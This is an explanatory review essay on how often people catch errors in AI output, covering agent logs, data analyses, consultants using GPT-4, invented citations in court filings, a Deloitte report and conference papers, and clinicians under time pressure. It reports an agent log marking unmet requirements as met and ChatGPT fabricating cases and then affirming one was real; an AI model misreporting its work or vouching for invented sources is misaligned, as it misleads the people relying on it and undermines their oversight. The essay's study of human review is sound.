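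The extra confidence in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study may have come partly from green ticks. The researchers made the displays by hand and followed the agent's log, so a requirement that the log wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. If the pizza order had appeared in this display, "three items in the cart" would presumably have had one too. Live pages avoid that problem, but some people in the *HANSEL* experiment mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, without examining whether those actions were correct.

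Nine of the 12 participants in the third study also checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, often while missing an error elsewhere. In the aquarium task, for example, someone could confirm that the agent had multiplied by four correctly without checking where the child's price came from.

The agent ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third, and OpenAI has since replaced both. A newer agent would probably find the child's price more often, but users might not be any better at noticing when it failed to.

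### Answers that depend on what the user wants

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that user review will remain important even as agents improve, because people often don't know exactly what they want until they see some results. Several participants changed their goal partway through, for example by adding dishes to an order once they saw the menu. Another asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five of the six, and decided this was "probably good enough". In the third study, three people disagreed with assumptions listed in the display.

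The three participants who wanted different ticket prices show why people would still need to review a better agent's work. The agent could find every price on the aquarium's calendar and still have no information on whether the family would visit at weekends, which the parents may not have decided yet.

I think this is a good argument for giving users a say in such choices, but it doesn't show that they will notice the choices in a log. *Agentic Path Maps* tested this with 48 people with some training in statistics who were reviewing an AI system's analysis of a dataset. Asked what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative to a choice in the analysis. Another ten said in general terms that they would change the method or the variables.

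Each participant saw a single analysis with an extreme result for one dataset, and several defensible analyses with different results for another. They gave an estimate before and after each review. Their estimates moved less towards an extreme result when they saw several analyses (effect size −0.63), but they spent over two minutes longer reviewing. This doesn't prove they could pick the analysis that suited their purpose, since people who see a range of results may settle near the middle.

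A parent shown one aquarium total for Washington residents and another for everyone else would know immediately which applies, without having to spot an unticked box in a screenshot.

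## Data analysis and business recommendations with a wrong conclusion

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) describes a 2023 experiment in which 373 management consultants were given a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. They worked for Boston Consulting Group, which hires about 1% of its applicants.

Each consultant had to tell the head of an invented company which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and a file of interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete on its own, but the interviews contained details that changed how to read it. For example, a spreadsheet might show one brand growing fastest, while a sales manager mentions that most of the growth came from a single order. The researchers pretested the case several times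 to make sure GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and both files.

One group worked without AI, another could use GPT-4, and a third could use GPT-4 and received videos and documents on writing good prompts.

| Group | People | Chose the right brand | Average time | Average rating of the recommendation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
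| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompt training | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

People with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. That is a relative drop of about 23%, not the 19% stated in the abstract. The training may have lowered accuracy further, though the gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Other consultants and business students rated how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was right. Wrong recommendations written without AI averaged 5.3. Those written with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher, after adjustment for differences between participants. That puts them at around 7, above the 6.0 average for right recommendations written without AI. The comparison is rough because only 20 people without AI chose the wrong brand. Still, a manager reading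 these recommendations could not have relied on good writing as a sign of good analysis.

The experiment counted wrong final answers, so it shows only indirectly how many consultants missed GPT-4's error. In the two AI groups, 85 people chose the wrong brand. At the error rate of the group without AI, about 38 would have done so, which leaves about 47 extra wrong answers. A right answer doesn't prove that a consultant noticed an error, because they may have solved the case before asking GPT-4.

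The gap between the groups is consistent with automation bias, since the evidence against GPT-4's answer was in interviews that everyone could read. The shorter working times are weaker evidence that people skipped the interviews, because GPT-4 also saves time on writing. The result also comes from a single case, which the researchers designed around the weaknesses of a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

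### Checking the steps and checking the data

People can check an AI-made analysis by reading what the AI did or by checking whether the numbers make sense. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 people with data analysis experience do both. The analyses came from Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that wrote and ran code on an uploaded file. Participants could see its explanation and code, the original data, and tables of intermediate results.

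An invented example shows why the two kinds of check find different errors. A shop took 200 orders in November, and customers returned 20 of them, a return rate of 10%. The owner asks an AI system to calculate this rate. The orders and refunds are in separate tables, so its program joins them by matching each order with its refunds. Ten of the returned orders had two refunds, one for the goods and one for the postage, so each of those orders takes up two rows in the joined table. The program might also divide by the 180 orders marked "delivered" and leave out the ones marked "returned".

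| What the program does | Returned | Total | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts each order once | 20 | 200 | 10.0% |
| Counts the duplicated rows | 30 | 210 | 14.3% |
| Divides by delivered orders only | 20 | 180 | 11.1% |
| Makes both mistakes | 30 | 180 | 16.7% |

The code runs every time, and none of these rates looks absurd. But if the owner had decided to drop the supplier when returns went above 12%, the supplier would lose the contract because of the duplicated rows. *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026) warns that code can run successfully even when its joins and totals don't match the intended analysis.

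Someone who checks the steps may find nothing wrong with "match orders with refunds, count the returns, divide by the total", but checking the data shows that the table has 210 rows for only 200 orders. The wrong denominator is easier to find from the steps, because the table is fine and the code divides by the wrong total.

Gu and colleagues used errors that Code Interpreter had made itself, several of them similar to these.

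| Question | What the AI did | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| How many different products bought in November came back? | Added up the units returned | Counting the distinct products among the returned orders |
| What are the five top-rated Nivea products? | Left out the brand "Nivea Men" | Searching the original table for "Nivea" |
| How many flights does each airline have into the busiest city? | Counted booking rows | Seeing the same flight code in several rows |
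| What share of shows is in each language and genre? | Divided by the wrong total | Adding up the percentages in the direction that should give 100 |

In the last case, the percentages added up to 100 across the languages within a genre, when they should have added up across the genres within a language. A quick check in the wrong direction would have made them look correct.

Participants started with the AI's steps in 41 of 52 checks. In 17 of the 31 cases where they suspected a problem but hadn't confirmed an error, they turned to the data next. So they often used the data to test a suspicion, much as the programmers who judged assertions looked for counterexamples mainly when they already had doubts. An analyst who finds the AI's steps convincing may therefore never check the data.

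Looking at the data doesn't help much if the person has already adopted the AI's reading of the question. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out how many returned products to expect, then approved the answer because the result table matched. The AI had counted units, so the participant was expecting units too. Other participants caught problems with knowledge from outside the analysis. One thought 2,800 flights sounded like a lot for one day, and another knew that *Jurassic World* isn't a Bollywood film.

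The paper doesn't give a detection rate, but its records imply a rough upper limit of 77%. Participants noticed a possible problem in 34 of the 52 checks, and at least four of those 34 were checks of correct answers. They therefore noticed something in at most 30 of the 39 wrong answers, and it wasn't always the actual error. The conditions were also favourable, because participants had just practised on a wrong answer, they had no time limit, and the researchers had prepared the intermediate tables for them.

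### Business staff who saw only the steps

Many people who ask AI for a sales analysis can't read code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten people in marketing, sales or business development who had no professional experience in programming or data science. The participants read plain-English descriptions of eight analyses by Llama 3.1, an older Meta model, and listed what was wrong with each. The researchers warned them every time that the AI often makes mistakes, and promised the three who did best a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

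Participants did not consistently find any of the flaws, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to a bad decision. One analysis was supposed to find how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed this, which they could do without statistics by comparing the request with the work.

Participants more often flagged something wrong in the text than something missing from it. Most didn't object when an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although people in marketing know how much holidays matter. When the task was to add variables that might help predict sales, nobody named one the AI had missed. Some of the participants' objections were mistaken. One person thought the AI should use more data to test its model than to train it, when analysts normally do the reverse.

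Virk and Liu then gave 18 new participants analyses with each step set out separately. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing analysis in this form noticed the single price. Four of nine noticed it when each step also included alternatives. Neither difference is reliable evidence of the layout's effect, because the groups were small and the second survey used newly generated analyses.

These participants saw a description without the tables behind it, so they could check only the steps. Several asked for charts or concrete figures. One, a chief marketing officer, complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". In the shop example, they couldn't have found the duplicates from a description that didn't mention the number of rows.

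### How many spreadsheet errors people find without AI

People missed calculation errors long before they had AI do the calculations. In Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students looked for eight planted errors in a spreadsheet. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors on average. When they inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three, the figure rose to 83%.

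The groups found no new errors at these meetings. They only pooled what their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found. If people missed errors independently of one another, three people who each find 63% would together find about 95%, because the chance that all three miss an error would be 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5%. The groups actually found 83%, which suggests that their members tended to miss the same errors. Even so, working in groups helped most with the types of error that individuals found hardest.

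The 63% is typical. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), a later review by Panko, reports an average of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 people. Some errors are much harder to find than others. In a study by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest, and fewer than 60% found even the simplest. According to the review, omissions are also particularly hard to detect, especially when the person who built the spreadsheet misunderstood the situation. For example, a profit formula can be valid even if it leaves out a cost.

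Spreadsheet users also can't test their work as easily as programmers can. In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), Panko notes that testing requires a known right answer to compare with, and for a complex spreadsheet the only answer available is often the spreadsheet's own. Colleagues commonly check whether the figures seem reasonable, but he found no evidence that this removes many errors or even catches the most serious ones.

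These figures are another reason not to blame AI for every missed error. The consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it, but no comparable experiment appears to have given analysts the same faulty spreadsheet, labeled in some cases as a human's work and in others as an AI's.

### Language models as spreadsheet inspectors

AI can also look for the errors. For *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), Thorne gave 20 language models a simple profit-and-loss spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found all 12, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, found two. The average was about eight, or 67%. That is close to the 63% for Panko's students, but the spreadsheets were different, so the results can't be used to rank people against models.

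The stronger models were generally good at finding formulas that referred to the wrong cells. Many models missed errors that a person might see at a glance, such as a price of 50 where the other rows had 500, or the misspelling "Decemeber". Several overlooked formulas that left fixed costs out of the profit, so models, like people, had trouble noticing omissions.

In a second, much harder test, Thorne gave the models formulas for classifying triangles, with four planted logic errors. Models earned one point for detecting each error and one for fixing it. The best score was 3 out of 8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had found every error in the profit-and-loss sheet, scored 1. No model noticed that the formulas for the shortest and middle sides returned the wrong variable.

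Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in this test, but nobody appears to have published a rerun with them. Today's best models would probably find all 12 errors in the easy spreadsheet, since one model already did in 2025. It is less clear how they would do on the triangles. Thorne's score also did not count false alarms.

Even a model that finds every faulty formula may not know whether the user wanted to count units or products.

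### Little evidence on present-day tools

People who use AI for data analysis today usually work with an agent that cleans the data, writes the code and draws the charts in one go. No study of these agents appears to have planted data errors and counted how many of them users caught. Recent research mostly describes how people check the agent's work.

*Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied people with little experience of data visualisation who made charts with ChatGPT. The researchers identified only three attempts to verify the data, such as asking for an equation or how the AI had combined the figures. More often, participants left the checking to ChatGPT or assumed that the output was reliable. One participant, whose charts averaged 2.4 design flaws, called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand". Design flaws don't mean that a chart's numbers are wrong, so the study is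 better evidence of how little people checked than of what they missed.

Specialists working on their own data check much more. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of ten scientists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. They used Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, running on Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. All ten inspected images to assess the agent's work, and four opened their data in a separate image viewer because the agent's static pictures didn't let them check what they needed to. Eight had trouble following what the agent was doing.

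The scientists knew their tissue samples well, which should help them notice an implausible result. But the study can't show how many errors they missed, because each scientist had a different dataset and goal, and there was no answer key.

Participants also didn't check every step equally. In a pilot session, one scientist closely inspected the outlines the agent had drawn around cells, then moved on to the later analysis, saying that other people would scrutinise the outlines more. The agent uses these outlines to decide which part of the image to measure for each cell, so a mistake in them would affect every later table and chart.

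## Invented sources in court filings, reports and papers

Checking whether a court case or journal article exists usually takes one search, but people have often signed documents without noticing that they cite works that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

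### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late, and on 1 March 2023 his lawyers filed a response that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) traced what each lawyer had done with the invented decisions.

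Steven Schwartz did the research with ChatGPT and wrote the response. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz wasn't licensed to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors but didn't look at any of the cited decisions. He was relying on a colleague of more than 25 years, so automation bias poorly explains his part in the failure.

Schwartz found two of ChatGPT's cases in a legal database. He also searched for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which ChatGPT had invented, and couldn't find it. It is unclear from the ruling whether he made that search before the first filing or a later one. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access. If that is true, he was like the programmers who ran a test that exposed a defect but didn't recognise the defect. But Castel found parts of his testimony not credible and concluded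 that both lawyers had acted in bad faith.

Two weeks after the filing, the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases, and that the few they had found didn't support the claims. The court couldn't find the missing cases either, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions. They handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The excerpt from *Varghese* starts with a claim over one man's death and then turns to another man, who couldn't board an overbooked flight. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

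### Two missing cases in an extradition appeal

By 2025 most lawyers had presumably heard of such mistakes. That June, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, cited two cases that don't exist, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*. It was representing Romanian courts that wanted two people extradited. The CPS later said the citations had probably come from AI. Sweeting's 2026 judgment in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* describes how far the citations got.

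| Date | Who had the citations | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2025 | The CPS lawyer reviewing the document | Didn't check it properly before it was filed |
| 12 June 2025 | The junior barrister for the Romanian side | Carried both cases over into a second document |
| 18 September 2025 | The judge deciding whether the appeal could go ahead | Gave permission without noticing the error |
| 2 February 2026 | The junior and senior barristers for the Romanian side | Left both cases out of a new written argument, without telling the court why |
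| 3 February 2026 | The lawyers for the two people facing extradition | Told the CPS that they couldn't find either case |

Nobody noticed the problem with the citations for eight months. Then, at almost the same time, both sides looked for the cases and could not find them. The hearing was on 10 February. People may be most likely to look up a source when they are about to argue about it, which would explain the timing.

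The junior barrister had also been unable to find the cases and had raised it with the CPS shortly before the other side did. But in March the CPS told the court that its barristers had missed the error until the other side pointed it out, and the judge's draft judgment repeated this before the court learned what had happened.

Managers reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same CPS lawyer and found no similar problems. Even if they would have spotted every invented citation, that result is consistent with up to about 5% of the lawyer's cases containing one. The review also can't show whether the lawyer usually caught invented citations or rarely received any.

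### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Opposing lawyers have a good reason to look up the sources in a court filing, but readers of a consultant's report may not have one. In December 2024 the Australian government hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which welfare recipients can lose payments. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later a journalist sent the government a list of errors that a welfare academic had found, according to correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Fortune (2025) names Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, as the person who alerted the media.

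| Source cited in the report | What the check found |
|---|---|
| Two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, cited on six pages | Crawford confirmed that neither exists, though she had written blog posts with similar titles |
| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams | It doesn't appear to exist |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney | The article exists under another title, and its argument doesn't fit the recommendation it was meant to support |

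The report also contained a made-up quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that the corrected version dropped more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes.

Both Deloitte's staff and the department could have looked up every reference before the report was published. Deloitte said it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case for formatting purposes. Nobody may have thought to check the results against the originals because these tasks sound clerical. A specialist who knows Crawford's real books is better placed to notice an unfamiliar one and may question it.

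Deloitte apologised for the citations, which it had first described to the department as poorly transcribed. The department complained that Deloitte hadn't disclosed the role of AI, and demanded back the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, roughly 22% of a contract worth about A$440,000. Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations.

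### References in accepted conference papers

Scientific papers get more scrutiny before publication than most consultants' reports. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report finding 100 invented references after scanning 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They work for GPTZero, which sells the detection software they used, so the company benefits from a high count.

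*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the same 100 references, so it isn't an independent count. They appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of those accepted. Three to five reviewers had seen each paper. The NeurIPS board told Fortune (2026) that it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations that year.

Some of the references should have been easy to recognize as fake, such as those listing "John Smith" and "Jane Doe" as authors. Others cited a real paper but changed the title slightly, dropped a co-author or guessed a first name from an initial. A search for one of these may bring up the real paper, and a hurried reader could take it for a match. These errors also do less harm, because readers can still find the work.

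*GhostCite* (2026), the best independent count, covers 56,381 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, including those from NeurIPS. University researchers used software to flag 2,530 suspicious references, then checked them by hand.

| Result of the check by hand | References |
|---|---|
| Real academic work | 1,301 |
| Website or other non-academic source | 490 |
| Real work with wrong details, such as the title or authors | 136 |
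| No trace in any major academic database | 603 |

So 71% of the flags were false alarms, and a count based on the software alone would have been more than three times too high. After the check, 486 papers (0.86%) had at least one untraceable reference. This is close to GPTZero's 1% but doesn't confirm it, because it averages over several conferences and six years, about half of them before ChatGPT.

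Other audits suggest that the problem is growing. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with a non-existent reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found three invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. Of 464 candidate references across all the publications examined, the audit counted only the 30 that the researchers could verify as invented, so it may have missed some.

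The authors could have caught these errors most easily, since they were supposed to have read the works they cited. In *GhostCite*'s survey of 97 researchers, 76.7% of the reviewers said they don't thoroughly check references. This is understandable, because looking up 50 references at a minute each would take most of an hour, and reviewers also have to judge the research.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

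Searching for a title won't reveal that a real source doesn't support the claim, or that a research summary dropped a qualifier. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts ten invented cases in the *Mata* filing and seven real ones that were misrepresented. The invented *Varghese* opinion cited real decisions to support points about bankruptcy law, but one of them was about penalties for a lawyer's misconduct.

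Correcting a citation can also leave the false claim in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal principles. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a correction the next day. The defendants noticed that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

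A second CPS case, reported by Rose (2026) in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, shows how much harder it is to settle whether a source supports a claim than whether it exists. A prosecutor's written decision cited a case called *R v J* three times, and everyone agreed that it didn't exist. The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009, but the claimant's lawyers argued that that case didn't contain the principles she had relied on. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" and decided the challenge on whether the principles were wrong in law. They didn't say how the citation had got into the record, so AI may not have been involved.

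Opponents raised the problem in all three of these court cases, but that doesn't show that they usually do. No study appears to have measured how often readers notice that a real source fails to support a claim. *GhostCite* tested only whether references exist. I expect readers to catch far fewer misused sources than invented ones, because checking what a source says takes longer than checking that it exists, and finding the source looks like confirmation.

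Misused sources may also make up a larger share of errors as AI systems improve. Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Because these tools work from real documents, they may misstate what a case established more often than they invent one.

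### Why 2,334 cases don't give a detection rate

Charlotin's count of filings with hallucinated content fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter count was 117 in late November. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI. The count could also have fallen because lawyers became more careful or because judges no longer bother to mention invented cases. Recent figures may rise as courts rule on older filings and Charlotin finds the rulings.

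An error normally enters the database only after a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. Leaving aside cases that Charlotin himself misses, the count depends on three quantities:

recorded cases = drafts with an invented source × share the author misses × share that a court later identifies

If 1,000 drafts each contain an invented source and their authors miss half, 500 are filed with the error. The database gains 200 cases if courts identify 40% of those filings, and 400 if they identify 80%. The count can therefore double without any change in how well authors check. Like an audit of finished work, it also can't show what share of invented sources authors catch, because it leaves out the ones they removed before filing.

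The database also can't show who checks best. Most of its cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate British collection of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents, attributes 64% to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers and law firms. Lee warns that these shares aren't comparative error rates. People without a lawyer may use AI more, check less or face opponents who are better at finding their mistakes.

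Successful checks rarely leave a public record. The lawyers in *Mata* hired their own counsel, who accidentally listed three of the invented cases in their brief's table of authorities. The new lawyers caught and corrected the mistake themselves, and it is on record only because Castel mentioned it in a footnote.

The conference audits show what share of papers contained an invented reference, but not how many such references authors and reviewers had already caught. GPTZero also found 50 invented references in papers still under review for another conference, ICLR 2026. Researchers could measure how many invented references the review process removes by checking the same papers before and after review and separately counting those rejected for other reasons.

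## Expertise, time pressure and how rarely errors appear

Experienced radiologists resist wrong AI advice better than beginners do, but they still accept a lot of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

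| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners. A hospital that looked only at cases with right suggestions would therefore conclude that experience hardly mattered. The figures don't show how accurate anyone would have been without a suggestion.

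Doctors sometimes abandon a correct answer after seeing an AI's wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. In 48 cases the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those the doctor gave up the correct answer. In 15 of the 17, the doctor had judged that at least one cited source supported the AI's answer, so most were misled by the evidence rather than simply deferring to the AI. Overall, the AI still raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

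### When knowledge of the subject helps

Expertise doesn't always help. Programmers with more Python skill resolved more silent defects, but programming experience made no measurable difference when people judged AI-written assertions. The results may differ because of what each task required. To reject the assertion about shared list items, people needed to think of a list with a repeated item, and even an experienced programmer can fail to think of one.

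Knowledge probably helps most when an error contradicts something the person already knows, such as when a patient's note records their spouse's transplant history as their own. But an experienced lawyer can't tell from the name alone that *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* is invented, and an accountant is no more likely than anyone else to know what an aquarium charges for a five-year-old. People have to look something up to catch these errors, and expertise helps only if it makes them suspicious enough to do so.

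### Doctors trained to question a chatbot

There is less evidence that familiarity with AI helps people notice errors than there is for knowledge of the subject. Programmers who often used AI agents found no more silent defects than those who rarely did.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered what chatbots can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the doctors, picked at random, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

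| Measure | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores on those three, the whole drop came from the three cases with wrong advice, and the doctors scored about 62% on those cases by both measures. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

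The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It also had no group without a chatbot. In a separate trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 AI-trained doctors, also in Pakistan, scored 71.4% with access to a chatbot and 42.6% with only conventional resources.

Easier cases in the trial with planted errors may explain why doctors scored higher with wrong advice (62%) than with no advice (43%). The scoring may also have raised the 62% figure. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced in Syfrah (2025), doctors earned points for the diagnosis, for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, and for suggesting next steps. A chatbot can supply some of those findings and next steps even when its main conclusion is wrong.

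In the trial without planted errors, the chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it. So despite their training, those doctors also failed to make full use of good advice.

Neither trial measured detection directly. A doctor may distrust a recommendation and still not know what is wrong with the patient.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer to study time limits and rewards. In an invented puzzle of the same kind, a mug and a spoon cost $11 together, and the mug costs $10 more than the spoon. Many people will say the spoon costs $1, but it costs 50 cents. Participants could ask a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, each with a short explanation.

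The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71% when it was set to give right answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles and followed the wrong answers it gave them 80% of the time.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data show how often people adopted the answer but provide little evidence of how carefully they checked it. Someone who studied the explanation and found it convincing counts the same as someone who copied the answer without reading it.

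For the second experiment, they gave about half of 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time.

| Measure | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the puzzle without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Opened the chatbot when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its wrong answers | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Followed its right answers | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Regular chatbot users' accuracy when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

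Time pressure clearly reduced accuracy, but people who opened the chatbot didn't follow its wrong answers any more often. Part of the drop in accuracy occurred because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. That may also explain why people followed the chatbot's right answers less often, since some presumably ran out of time before typing anything.

In a pooled analysis of all the experiments, which gives slightly different percentages, participants under time pressure rejected 20% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with roughly 24% without time pressure. They rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in only 6% of cases, compared with about 18%. The time limit may therefore have reduced people's ability to correct the chatbot more than their willingness to doubt it. It is unclear whether they checked its answers less, because nobody recorded how they worked through the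 puzzles.

### Rewards and immediate feedback

In a third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid one group $0.20 for each right answer, plus an entry into a $20 lottery. They also told this group after every puzzle whether the answer was right. The other group received no bonus and no feedback.

| Measure | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
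| Rejected the chatbot's right answers | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The pooled rejection rates give a rough d' of 0.3 without the bonus and feedback and 1.2 with them, so the group that received them was better at telling errors from correct output, not just more suspicious of everything.

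The experiment can't separate the effects of the money from those of the feedback. Most jobs also don't offer such immediate feedback. For example, nobody tells a doctor, seconds after they sign a note, that it left out a symptom. Even with both money and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers they received.

### Time pressure in longer and more expert work

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate in view. Both times, they had to hurry on half of the images.

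In about 7% of cases, an expert replaced a correct first estimate with a wrong one after seeing inaccurate AI advice. This was no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The experts also gave the AI's figure more weight when they were short of time. Overall, the AI's figure influenced their final estimate almost as much as their own first estimate did. For example, someone who first estimated 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% might settle on a figure just below 50%.

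Some of the 7% could have happened without AI. People who estimate a percentage by eye rarely give exactly the same figure two weeks later, and a small change can turn a correct estimate into a wrong one.

More time doesn't help much if people spend it using a chatbot. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asked them to write an essay defending a decision. People had 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot from the start, others only in the last third, and others not at all.

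With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone. With 30 minutes, they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the work of people who began alone but barely helped those with early access. The experiment didn't measure error detection, but someone who remembers less of a source is less likely to notice when a summary omits part of it.

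### Fatigue from checking

Checking AI output takes effort, which may build up over a session. In *When Help Hurts* (2026), Fan, Liu and colleagues had 60 people complete three Python tasks with and without AI. The assistant always used the same model but offered help either as suggestions in the code, in a chat or through a structured form. AI made the work faster and more accurate, and participants reported a lower workload.

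Fan and colleagues also calculated a "verification load" from signs such as failed runs, pauses, rewritten code and the time until a program first compiled. This load partly explained why stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next. Hard tasks also cause failed runs and pauses, though, so the load doesn't measure checking alone. The study apparently didn't measure how many of the AI's errors people caught, so it didn't test the plausible idea that tired programmers miss more of them.

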